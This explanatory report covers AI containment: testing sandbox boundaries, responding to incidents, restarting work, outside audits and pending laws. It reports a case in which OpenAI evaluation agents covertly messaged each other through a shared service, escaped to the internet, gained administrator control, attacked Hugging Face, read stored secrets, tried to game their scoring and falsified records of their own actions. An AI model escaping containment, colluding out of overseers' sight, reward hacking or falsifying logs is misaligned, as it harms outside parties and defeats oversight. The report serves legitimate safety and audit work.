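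She can do this much faster than with a person. In a copy of Range 4 with no model under test, she could plant 299 different faults in a few days and learn whether the verifier finds 99 per cent of faults like those. She has to repeat the test whenever someone changes the verifier's model, instructions or sensitivity. Ruth's team shouldn't control any of these, because an operator who did could silence an inconvenient alarm without persuading anyone.

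Joel's own work becomes harder once software catches the common faults, because the ones left for him are rarer and stranger. The experiments on rare targets suggest he will be more likely to miss them, so Ines should keep planting faults to test him as well as the software.

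## What to do when a check finds something

Suppose Joel finds an open route in Range 4 while a model is halfway through a 30-hour run. Marta can close the route in minutes, but if she does nothing else, nobody will learn how long it was open, what the model did with it, or whether other ranges have the same fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before then, but the evaluations that led to the break-in still went ahead.

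### Four warnings at OpenAI

The models' sandboxes let them fetch software through a shared internal service, much like Range 4's software server. In May the models began using the service to leave each other messages, which nobody had intended. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI later found that, on the same day, agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the credential use was connected to the July break-in, but anyone who had asked in May what the agents did online might have discovered it.

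On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cyber evaluation and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the alert may have looked harmless because the agents were taking part in a hacking exercise.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. The responders opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of this response did not know about the message board, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it.

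Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data.

The fourth warning was an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual use of credentials. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. On 20 July the company linked its models to the Hugging Face attack.

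The leaders might still have decided in July to resume if they had known about the message board, but OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The July repair also changed the service but not the model. The model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that the model's probing of its surroundings had increased over part of that training. The evaluation's 898 tasks still included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. After the repair, the model still faced these tasks and could look for another way out.

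### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI.

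About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored their answers so that they could cheat. A weekly meeting about odd findings would have been far too slow, because more than 50 agents found the message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of its first message in July.

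The investigators did not examine the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response and planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, and the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings.

Other limits affected what they could conclude about the agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

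A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants broader inquiries, in which investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned repairs address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so a company has to decide what to stop long before it has the results.

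### The first hour

OpenAI gives responders up to 30 minutes to resolve a severe alert, and they can end the experiment sooner. The company is working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the staff on duty might not have rated this one that severe. OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitoring detects something, so the pause can come more than 30 minutes after detection.

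According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices the three agencies published in October call for a shutdown policy covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. The failed-monitor case is easy to forget because it may produce no alarm. If Range 4's monitor goes down at night, the run should pause even though nobody has seen the model do anything wrong.

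Anyone who finds an open route in Range 4 should be able to pause the range, including Joel and the most junior tester on Ruth's team. Joel pauses the range before he rings Marta. If she doesn't answer within ten minutes, he rings her deputy. Marta tells Ruth and the head of security within the hour.

She then writes the finding in a log that covers every range in the company, and searches that log for earlier findings about the same boundary, model or shared service. OpenAI's July responders needed this information. As with a dismissed flag, the entry should give facts, such as "an agent reached an outside address at 9:12", so that a colleague who finds something similar a month later can connect the two.

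### Preserving evidence and searching for the same fault

Marta next has to make the range safe without destroying evidence. She disconnects the machines from the network but leaves them running, because switching them off would erase their memory. She then copies the memory, disks, settings, logs and transcripts to storage that neither the models nor Ruth's team can edit. Nobody rebuilds the range until she has finished copying.

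Preserving evidence can conflict with good containment practice. The US agencies recommend using each machine only once where possible, and a company that does so may delete each one when its run ends. They also recommend keeping the model's weights and its environment for as long as an investigation needs them. The company should therefore suspend automatic deletion across the range as soon as a check finds something.

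Preserved files helped OpenAI connect its models to the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had come across the same account. OpenAI also copied the message board that day, and the outside investigators later used the copy to reconstruct who had written what.

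Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the sandboxes had reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, apparently as small tests. Marta can compare the model's transcript with network logs kept outside the sandbox.

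She should also keep machines that don't look suspicious. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit they received 1,196, chosen because the agents had been in contact with the message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report between the first and last visits.

Marta should also look for similar faults elsewhere. If the software server opened the route, she has to warn the forty other teams that use it. If an engineer opened it by hand, she checks the other ranges where that engineer has worked, without assuming the engineer was careless. If a model used the route, she has to find out where else that model is running.

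Finding every copy of a model can be difficult. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down. OpenAI is now developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. These tools will need a complete list of what is running.

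### Telling people outside the company

Some outsiders need to know before the investigation ends, including the maker of any faulty software, the owner of any system the model reached, and any other developer that uses the same environment. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the first weakness on 6 July, a day after opening the incident. It told Hugging Face about its models' likely involvement on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

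By then Hugging Face had already been dealing with an attack without knowing who was behind it. A company in that position can use even an incomplete warning. Marta's first call only needs to include the time, the address the model reached and any credentials it used, and she can explain the cause later.

An open route that no model has used is also worth reporting. According to National Law Review, the US agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask companies to share near-misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and to publish details of incidents as early as feasible where appropriate. If Range 4's route came from a fault in widely used software, a report could help other companies close the same route in their own systems.

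### Restart as a separate decision

A reasonable suspicion is enough to stop a run, but restarting it requires evidence that the boundary now holds. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why restarting needs the higher standard. Its responders had taken the normal steps in a repair, blocking the weakness they knew about and rebuilding the service, but the models found a different weakness within about a day.

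After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to new environments.

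OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. To resume, research work needed stronger sandboxes and network isolation, and training and evaluation with tools needed monitoring if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The strictest security rules applied to cyber work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Before the largest run went ahead, OpenAI wanted smaller runs to see how the model behaved, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

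The pause was expensive, and so are the new controls. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber projects were still waiting to meet the new standard when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August.

Outsiders had little basis for judging these conditions at first because, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had not yet published its full technical account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". The technical report, published on 26 August, explains the new controls in more detail but gives no measurable threshold for "more evidence of alignment". When OpenAI paused work again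 in September, outsiders could not use the August conditions to work out when that pause should end.

Anthropic has also resumed testing. The practices it had adopted by the end of August, such as closing sandboxes to the internet by default, are easier to verify than OpenAI's conditions, because an outsider could check whether a sandbox is closed more easily than whether a model is well aligned. But OpenAI's conditions for its largest run also cover the model's behaviour, which the conditions for its 7 July restart did not.

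Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's stated conditions require outside approval for a restart. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee reviewed its response to the incident, but it doesn't say whether either had to approve each restart, or who approved resuming evaluations on 7 July. Its new response plan will define who may approve restoring work. Anthropic's own staff can judge whether its conditions are met. AISI had outside help from the National Cyber Security Centre before it resumed, but that isn't the same as needing outside consent.

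Before a restart, the US agencies want the company to confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, and to get senior leaders' approval. Those leaders may want the results as much as Ruth does, so restarting Range 4 after a serious finding should also require approval from the head of security, who should be able to refuse.

Before deciding, that person should know what caused the fault and have read every earlier finding about the boundary. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should repeat the failed test. If a model found the gap, another copy of that model should attack the repaired boundary, inside a second closed environment. The first run after the restart should be short, and a person should watch it. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can combine to open a new gap over a few days or weeks, so Joel should come back the following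 week even if the first run goes well.

### How findings become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people who take safety seriously can go on working despite warnings. Her case was the US space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of its booster rockets.

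Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for any damage, but each time, the engineers analysed it, found a reason to think it was tolerable, and approved the next flight. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved had followed their procedures, but what they accepted as normal had shifted a little at a time.

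On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters recommended waiting because of the cold. As at the Davis-Besse reactor, those who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, and the company's managers then withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's case fits this pattern only in part. The June decision to let the run continue looks similar, because responders had found agents doing something the environment was meant to prevent and judged that it didn't require a stop. But the leaders in July didn't know about the message board, so they can't have grown used to it. Another of Vaughan's terms, "structural secrecy", describes the July decision better. It refers to the way an organisation's divisions can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

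When each team sees only part of the evidence, its decisions can look sensible. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that models are systematically working around their limits, and that an odd event like the one in May is four times as likely if they are. A team that sees one such event should raise its estimate to about 4 per cent, and might reasonably fix the fault and carry on. Someone who sees three independent events of this kind should raise the estimate to about 39 per cent, which is enough to stop the work.

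This is the main reason for Marta's company-wide log. Writing down in advance how many repeats are acceptable also helps. If the same boundary fails twice in a month, the second failure should count as a more serious finding, even if the engineers can explain both.

### Why stopping every time can backfire

A company that stops all work for every anomaly may get fewer reports. If Joel reports a harmless difference between two settings files and the stop makes Ruth lose a 30-hour run, she will be annoyed, and he may fix the next one himself without reporting it. People then have a reason to describe findings mildly or check less carefully.

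In the example above, the person keeping the log needs to hear about all three events. If witnesses report half of what they see, that person hears about all three 12.5 per cent of the time. If they report 90 per cent, this rises to about 73 per cent. A strict stopping rule can therefore make the company less safe if it discourages reporting.

Blameless reporting, which Anthropic says it practises, is one way to make people less hesitant to report faults. In Range 4, the engineer who left a route open should be able to say so without harming her next pay review. That protection shouldn't cover hiding a known fault or falsifying a record. But blameless reporting doesn't restore Ruth's lost run, so people will still hesitate if every report stops the work.

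The other remedy is to match the response to the finding. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a think tank's framework, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for handling incidents with models already in public use. A company decides in advance which events will trigger a response, then ranks incidents by impact and urgency. The US agencies recommend severity scores too, along with practice drills and a channel for incoming reports. OpenAI is writing triggers for attempts to get around a boundary and for unauthorised communication between agents.

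For Range 4, the grades might look like this:

| Finding | What stops | Who hears, and when | Who approves restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings differ from the approved file, but no route is open | Nothing | Marta, the same day | No approval needed |
| A route is open, but the logs show that no model used it | All runs until the route is closed | Marta at once; the head of security that day | Marta and her director |
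| A model used the route, or tried to get around a boundary | All runs in the range | Marta and the head of security at once; the director within an hour | The director and the head of security |
| A model reached an outside system | That model, everywhere in the company | All of the above at once; the outside party and the chief executive that day | The chief executive and the head of security, after reading Ines's opinion |

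The grades in this table depend on what happened, not on what the person on call thinks the model meant to do. Grading based on that person's view of intent can fail in the same way as the decision on 27 June. Agents scanning the network and passing messages through a shared service would belong in the third row, even if the responder thought this activity was part of the exercise.

Some stops will still prove unnecessary. The company should count them and publish the number internally, so that Ruth can argue for changing a grade that keeps stopping harmless work. She should make that argument between incidents.

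### Which developers have published a plan

There is little public information about how AI developers would respond to a containment failure. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safety practices for frontier AI, assessed the public plans of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, gives the main results.

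Guidelight scored the companies against six priority practices from its own standard. These include recording and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases, bringing in independent checkers and publishing the results. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta came last. Guidelight concluded that, as far as the public evidence showed, the companies had few containment protocols ready for an emergency.

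OpenAI earned its score mostly for its past actions. It had paused or stopped work several times after safety incidents and had described steps it took before restarting. Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline, and that the company has used this process.

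The scores measure what companies have disclosed, so a low one doesn't prove that a company has no plan. A company that has had a public incident can also score higher, because it then has to explain its response. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked OpenAI's improved rating to the Hugging Face episode. The assessment came out before OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Anthropic's account of 31 August, so it doesn't reflect either.

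Developers have reasons to keep parts of a plan private, since a model or an attacker could exploit details of how responders detect a problem. But without revealing those details, a company can publish who has the power to stop a model, how soon that person must act and who has to agree to a restart. Adler argues that a plan should exist before the emergency and specify permissions, operating limits and the thresholds for taking a model offline.

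## Checks by outsiders: third-party audits and the law

Guidelight could score only the plans developers had published. An outside auditor with access to the company, such as Ines, can find out whether a plan works, and the public has more reason to believe her than to believe Marta or Joel. How much she can establish depends on how long she stays, what she is allowed to see and test, and whether the company can end her access if it dislikes her findings.

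### What an outsider adds

An outside reviewer may reach a conclusion that the company did not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

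An auditor who works for several developers can also connect findings that each developer would see only in part. An auditor with access to two of Irregular's customers could have warned the second as soon as the first found the open connection, if her contracts allowed it.

According to The Decoder, METR wants to investigate incidents by running the models involved, reading complete transcripts or environments, and interviewing staff. Ines needs somewhat different access to check containment. Most importantly, she needs a list of every place the company's models run, including those that belong to contractors. She also needs to read the live settings and logs, try forbidden connections, plant faults, and talk to engineers without their managers in the room.

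The company could leave a range off the list. To catch this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. If the company's chips did 100 units of work in October and the listed ranges and products account for 90, the rest was used for something Ines hasn't seen. The technique is still difficult, so in shorter audits she would probably have to accept the company's figures. Under the proposal, if the company refuses her access without a good reason, she would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

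### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor relies on the company's own statements. The levels cover all of a developer's safety and security risks. The third column below shows how they apply to containment.

| Level | Time and access | What Ines could conclude about containment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
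| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; models through an API, selected documents, some interviews | The written procedures looked sound during the audit, if the company told the truth | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews in several departments | The boundaries she tested held when she tested them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; access to any system or decision, with automatic monitoring | The boundaries hold today, if the monitoring is intact | Several million dollars a year |
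| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; separate audit teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | The boundaries hold today, even if the company is trying to deceive her | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Ines would read Joel's procedure and ask him about it. She would notice if the procedure had no connection test, but probably not if Joel had stopped running the test. Brundage and colleagues list gaps between documents and practice among the things this level can't detect.

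At AAL-2 the auditor would repeat some of the tests herself. This can expose carelessness, but only in the environments she tests. If two of the company's 100 environments are open and she tests ten at random, she has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one. Testing 50 raises this to about 75 per cent. Her conclusion also starts to go out of date once she leaves.

An auditor needs AAL-3 or AAL-4, where monitoring continues between visits, to say that containment holds today. AAL-3 still depends on the monitoring working as intended. AAL-4 is for people who think the company would cheat if it could, and its methods include bounties for whistleblowers and logs that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control, and think AAL-4 audits might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

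Neither level was available when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and thought the two might be ready in early and late 2027 respectively if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The dates are guesses, and the cost estimates have "very high uncertainty". Some of the authors also work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

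A company could probably achieve something close to AAL-3 sooner for a single boundary. The control program outside each sandbox could send the result of the automatic connection test straight to Ines, who would know within minutes if a test failed or a result didn't arrive. She would have current evidence about the internet rule in every listed environment without access to model weights or training data. But a dishonest company could send false results or run its models elsewhere.

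Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change, as Joel's signature on Range 4 does. There is no agreed standard for which changes to an AI system are large enough to make a conclusion lapse, and people would soon ignore a certificate that lapsed after every small edit.

### What the rules require

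Most current rules call for developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but few require an outside audit. The main U.S. federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a yearly outside audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and ongoing outside assessment of whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

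| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Act in force; Code voluntary | SB 53 in force; RAISE from 1 January 2027 | Bill | Bill |
| Who | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The same, with over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
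| How often | For each new model, with exceptions | No fixed audit | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| By whom | Outside evaluators; the European Commission can also appoint experts | Outside assessors, if the developer uses any | A qualified third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | A verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce |
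| Who chooses and pays | The developer, for evaluations under the Code | The developer | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result | The developer hires the verifier |
| Internal test environments | Risk assessment covers development, but outsiders evaluate the model | Developers must assess risks from internal use | Only as far as the developer's framework covers them | Yes, for internal use |
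| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

None of these rules requires anyone to test a containment boundary. Under the EU Code, a company could assign responsibility for risk under Commitment 8 and have outsiders evaluate a model's hacking skills without anyone checking the network around the test. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Code fully covers the risk of unintended model behaviour, and that SB 53 and RAISE only partly cover it.

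Illinois goes further than California and New York with SB 315, which calls for annual independent audits from 2028. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813 proposed state-supervised private bodies that could certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that drops its auditor would break a public promise but face no legal penalty.

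The FRONTIER Act contains much of the detail that matters for containment. The yearly auditor would have to examine the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for the framework and whether they have the power to carry it out, so the auditor could ask who the custodians are. The licensed verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If the verifier found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The government could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident.

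The bill is less clear about contractors. Its rules on ongoing assessment cover the developer's internal use of a model and its release to others, but the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to evaluate it. So when Marta's company sends a model to Range 7, it isn't deploying the model, and a lawyer could argue that it isn't using the model internally either. Adding a sentence to the bill that names contractor-run environments could settle this.

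Another bill has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test with an unreleased model.

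Both bills are still proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in some areas, including third-party audits, which could affect Illinois. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

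If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, developers would have a year to hire their first yearly auditor. The Department of Commerce would have about six months to write the rules for verifiers, and once it licensed the first verifier, the largest developers would have another year to get one. If the department used all its time, those developers might not need a verifier until the middle of 2028.

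King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill keeps the rules flexible as methods change, because it licenses verifiers to judge each framework. This helps containment, since a law that prescribed a particular firewall test would soon be out of date. But it leaves the quality of the check to the verifier. The department should at least require verifiers to test some boundaries themselves, because otherwise they could base their six-monthly reports on documents alone.

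### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give outsiders more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement began with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged material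 and some details of its models' architecture.

These terms are much better than those METR had for earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more cautiously.

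METR had extensive internal data for its November work on how fast Anthropic is developing AI, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that the company "redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

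Containment findings should need less redaction. Ines could publish that 98 of 100 environments passed on 12 October, and describe the other two after Marta has closed them. If Anthropic's embedded evaluators report on containment, the public would learn more from a result in this form than from a long report with its central numbers removed. But CNA does not mention whether METR may test boundaries or plant faults, and access to internal systems doesn't necessarily include permission to attack them.

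METR has a separate agreement to investigate the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic says METR has wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR will examine all four incidents, including the one from January that Anthropic had not yet studied as closely as the other three.

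METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its November report on the speed of AI development is a different project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear. Anthropic's published analysis mostly explains why the models behaved as they did. An outside account would be especially useful if it also established who was supposed to check the connection, as Casar asked in September. To find out, METR may need Irregular's records as well as Anthropic's, but the agreement Anthropic describes is between Anthropic and METR.

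### Few auditors and fewer clients

A rule that requires audits before there are enough auditors may produce poor audits. METR has six people at Anthropic. If five other developers wanted the same arrangement, that would take 30 more people, from a field in which many experts work for AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees take part as specialists on a larger team, but not lead an audit.

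The FRONTIER Act seems designed for a shortage of verifiers. Developers have no deadline for hiring one until the government has licensed a verifier with room for a client, and the Act calls for an annual public report on the market. It also lets verifiers subcontract parts of the work while remaining responsible for the result. The EU Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exceptions are sensible at first, but developers have little reason to help the market grow if they can go without an audit while it stays small.

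Containment work could start sooner than the rest. Many firms already test corporate networks for weaknesses, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using them as subcontractors. An engineer from such a firm can test Range 4's connections without knowing how to judge a model's intentions. But she will need a colleague who understands AI agents to help choose the faults and judge whether the monitor would detect a model's attempt to escape.

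Even a good auditor will have few clients to choose from, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees is a common warning sign. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and at least ten to keep each to 10 per cent or less. If five AI companies each paid $1 million, the auditor would need another $5 million from other clients to bring each down to 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

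METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free access to their models and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Taking no payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on companies for access. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that OpenAI could punish criticism by limiting access or not inviting the same investigators back.

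METR has said that such relationships affect its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the need for good relations with companies influenced the design of a pilot assessment, including a "silent exit option" for participants. METR also contested relatively few redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its candour lets readers allow for pressure that a less scrupulous auditor would not disclose.

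A long contract would help, since a company couldn't end it after one bad report, and a legal right of access would help too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withheld information its verifier reasonably needed could owe up to $1 million a day. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that random assignment from a licensed pool would be safer. Embedded evaluators may also grow too familiar with their hosts, so METR could rotate its six people and have someone who has never worked there review their conclusions.

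### Security and secrets

Every outsider with access is another person an attacker can target. METR had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Its investigation concluded that the attackers had reached no sensitive information in either case. The episode still shows that a small non-profit can attract the same attackers as a large company while having fewer people to defend against them.

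Auditors can limit the damage from a leak by holding less confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. At Anthropic, METR's team uses the company's equipment. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require its yearly auditor to read documents on the premises, and would let the developer restrict note-taking and copying.

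Restrictions like these can also weaken an audit. If Ines can't take notes, she may be unable to show later how she reached her conclusion, and nobody can repeat her work. A fair compromise is for her to leave the raw test output on a company machine where Marta's team can't edit it, and take away only the fingerprints of the files. A later auditor can then use the fingerprints to confirm that the output hasn't changed, and no secrets leave the building.

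### When an audit becomes a shield

An audit can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible after an accident. The developer might point to its certificate and the auditor to the limits of its contract. SB 813, as first proposed, would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would instead make licensed verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

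Under such a rule, the relatives suing TÜV SÜD over the dam at Brumadinho couldn't have won by proving that the inspectors were careless. They would have had to prove something close to deliberate wrongdoing. Claims for property damage alone would have failed even with that proof.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a single AI catastrophe could cause losses far larger than any audit firm could pay, and few firms might take the work without immunity. The bill also gives the government another way to punish bad verifiers. The government must revoke a verifier's licence when a model the verifier assessed falls short of the required safety, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report what they find.

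But a licence is worth little to a firm that is about to leave the business, and revoking it doesn't compensate the people who were harmed. It would be better to cap a verifier's liability at a multiple of its fee, and remove the cap if it signed for tests it hadn't done. A verifier would then survive if it had honestly tested Range 4 and missed an unknown flaw, but not if it had copied Joel's results. The developer should remain fully liable in both cases, because it decides whether to run the model.

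### Who checks the outside tester

Irregular and AISI were outside testers when models in their tests acted against other organisations. Evaluators like these can be expert at judging a model and still run it behind a boundary that nobody has tested. A new audit requirement could increase this risk if developers had to send unreleased models with weakened safeguards to a dozen firms, each with its own test environment.

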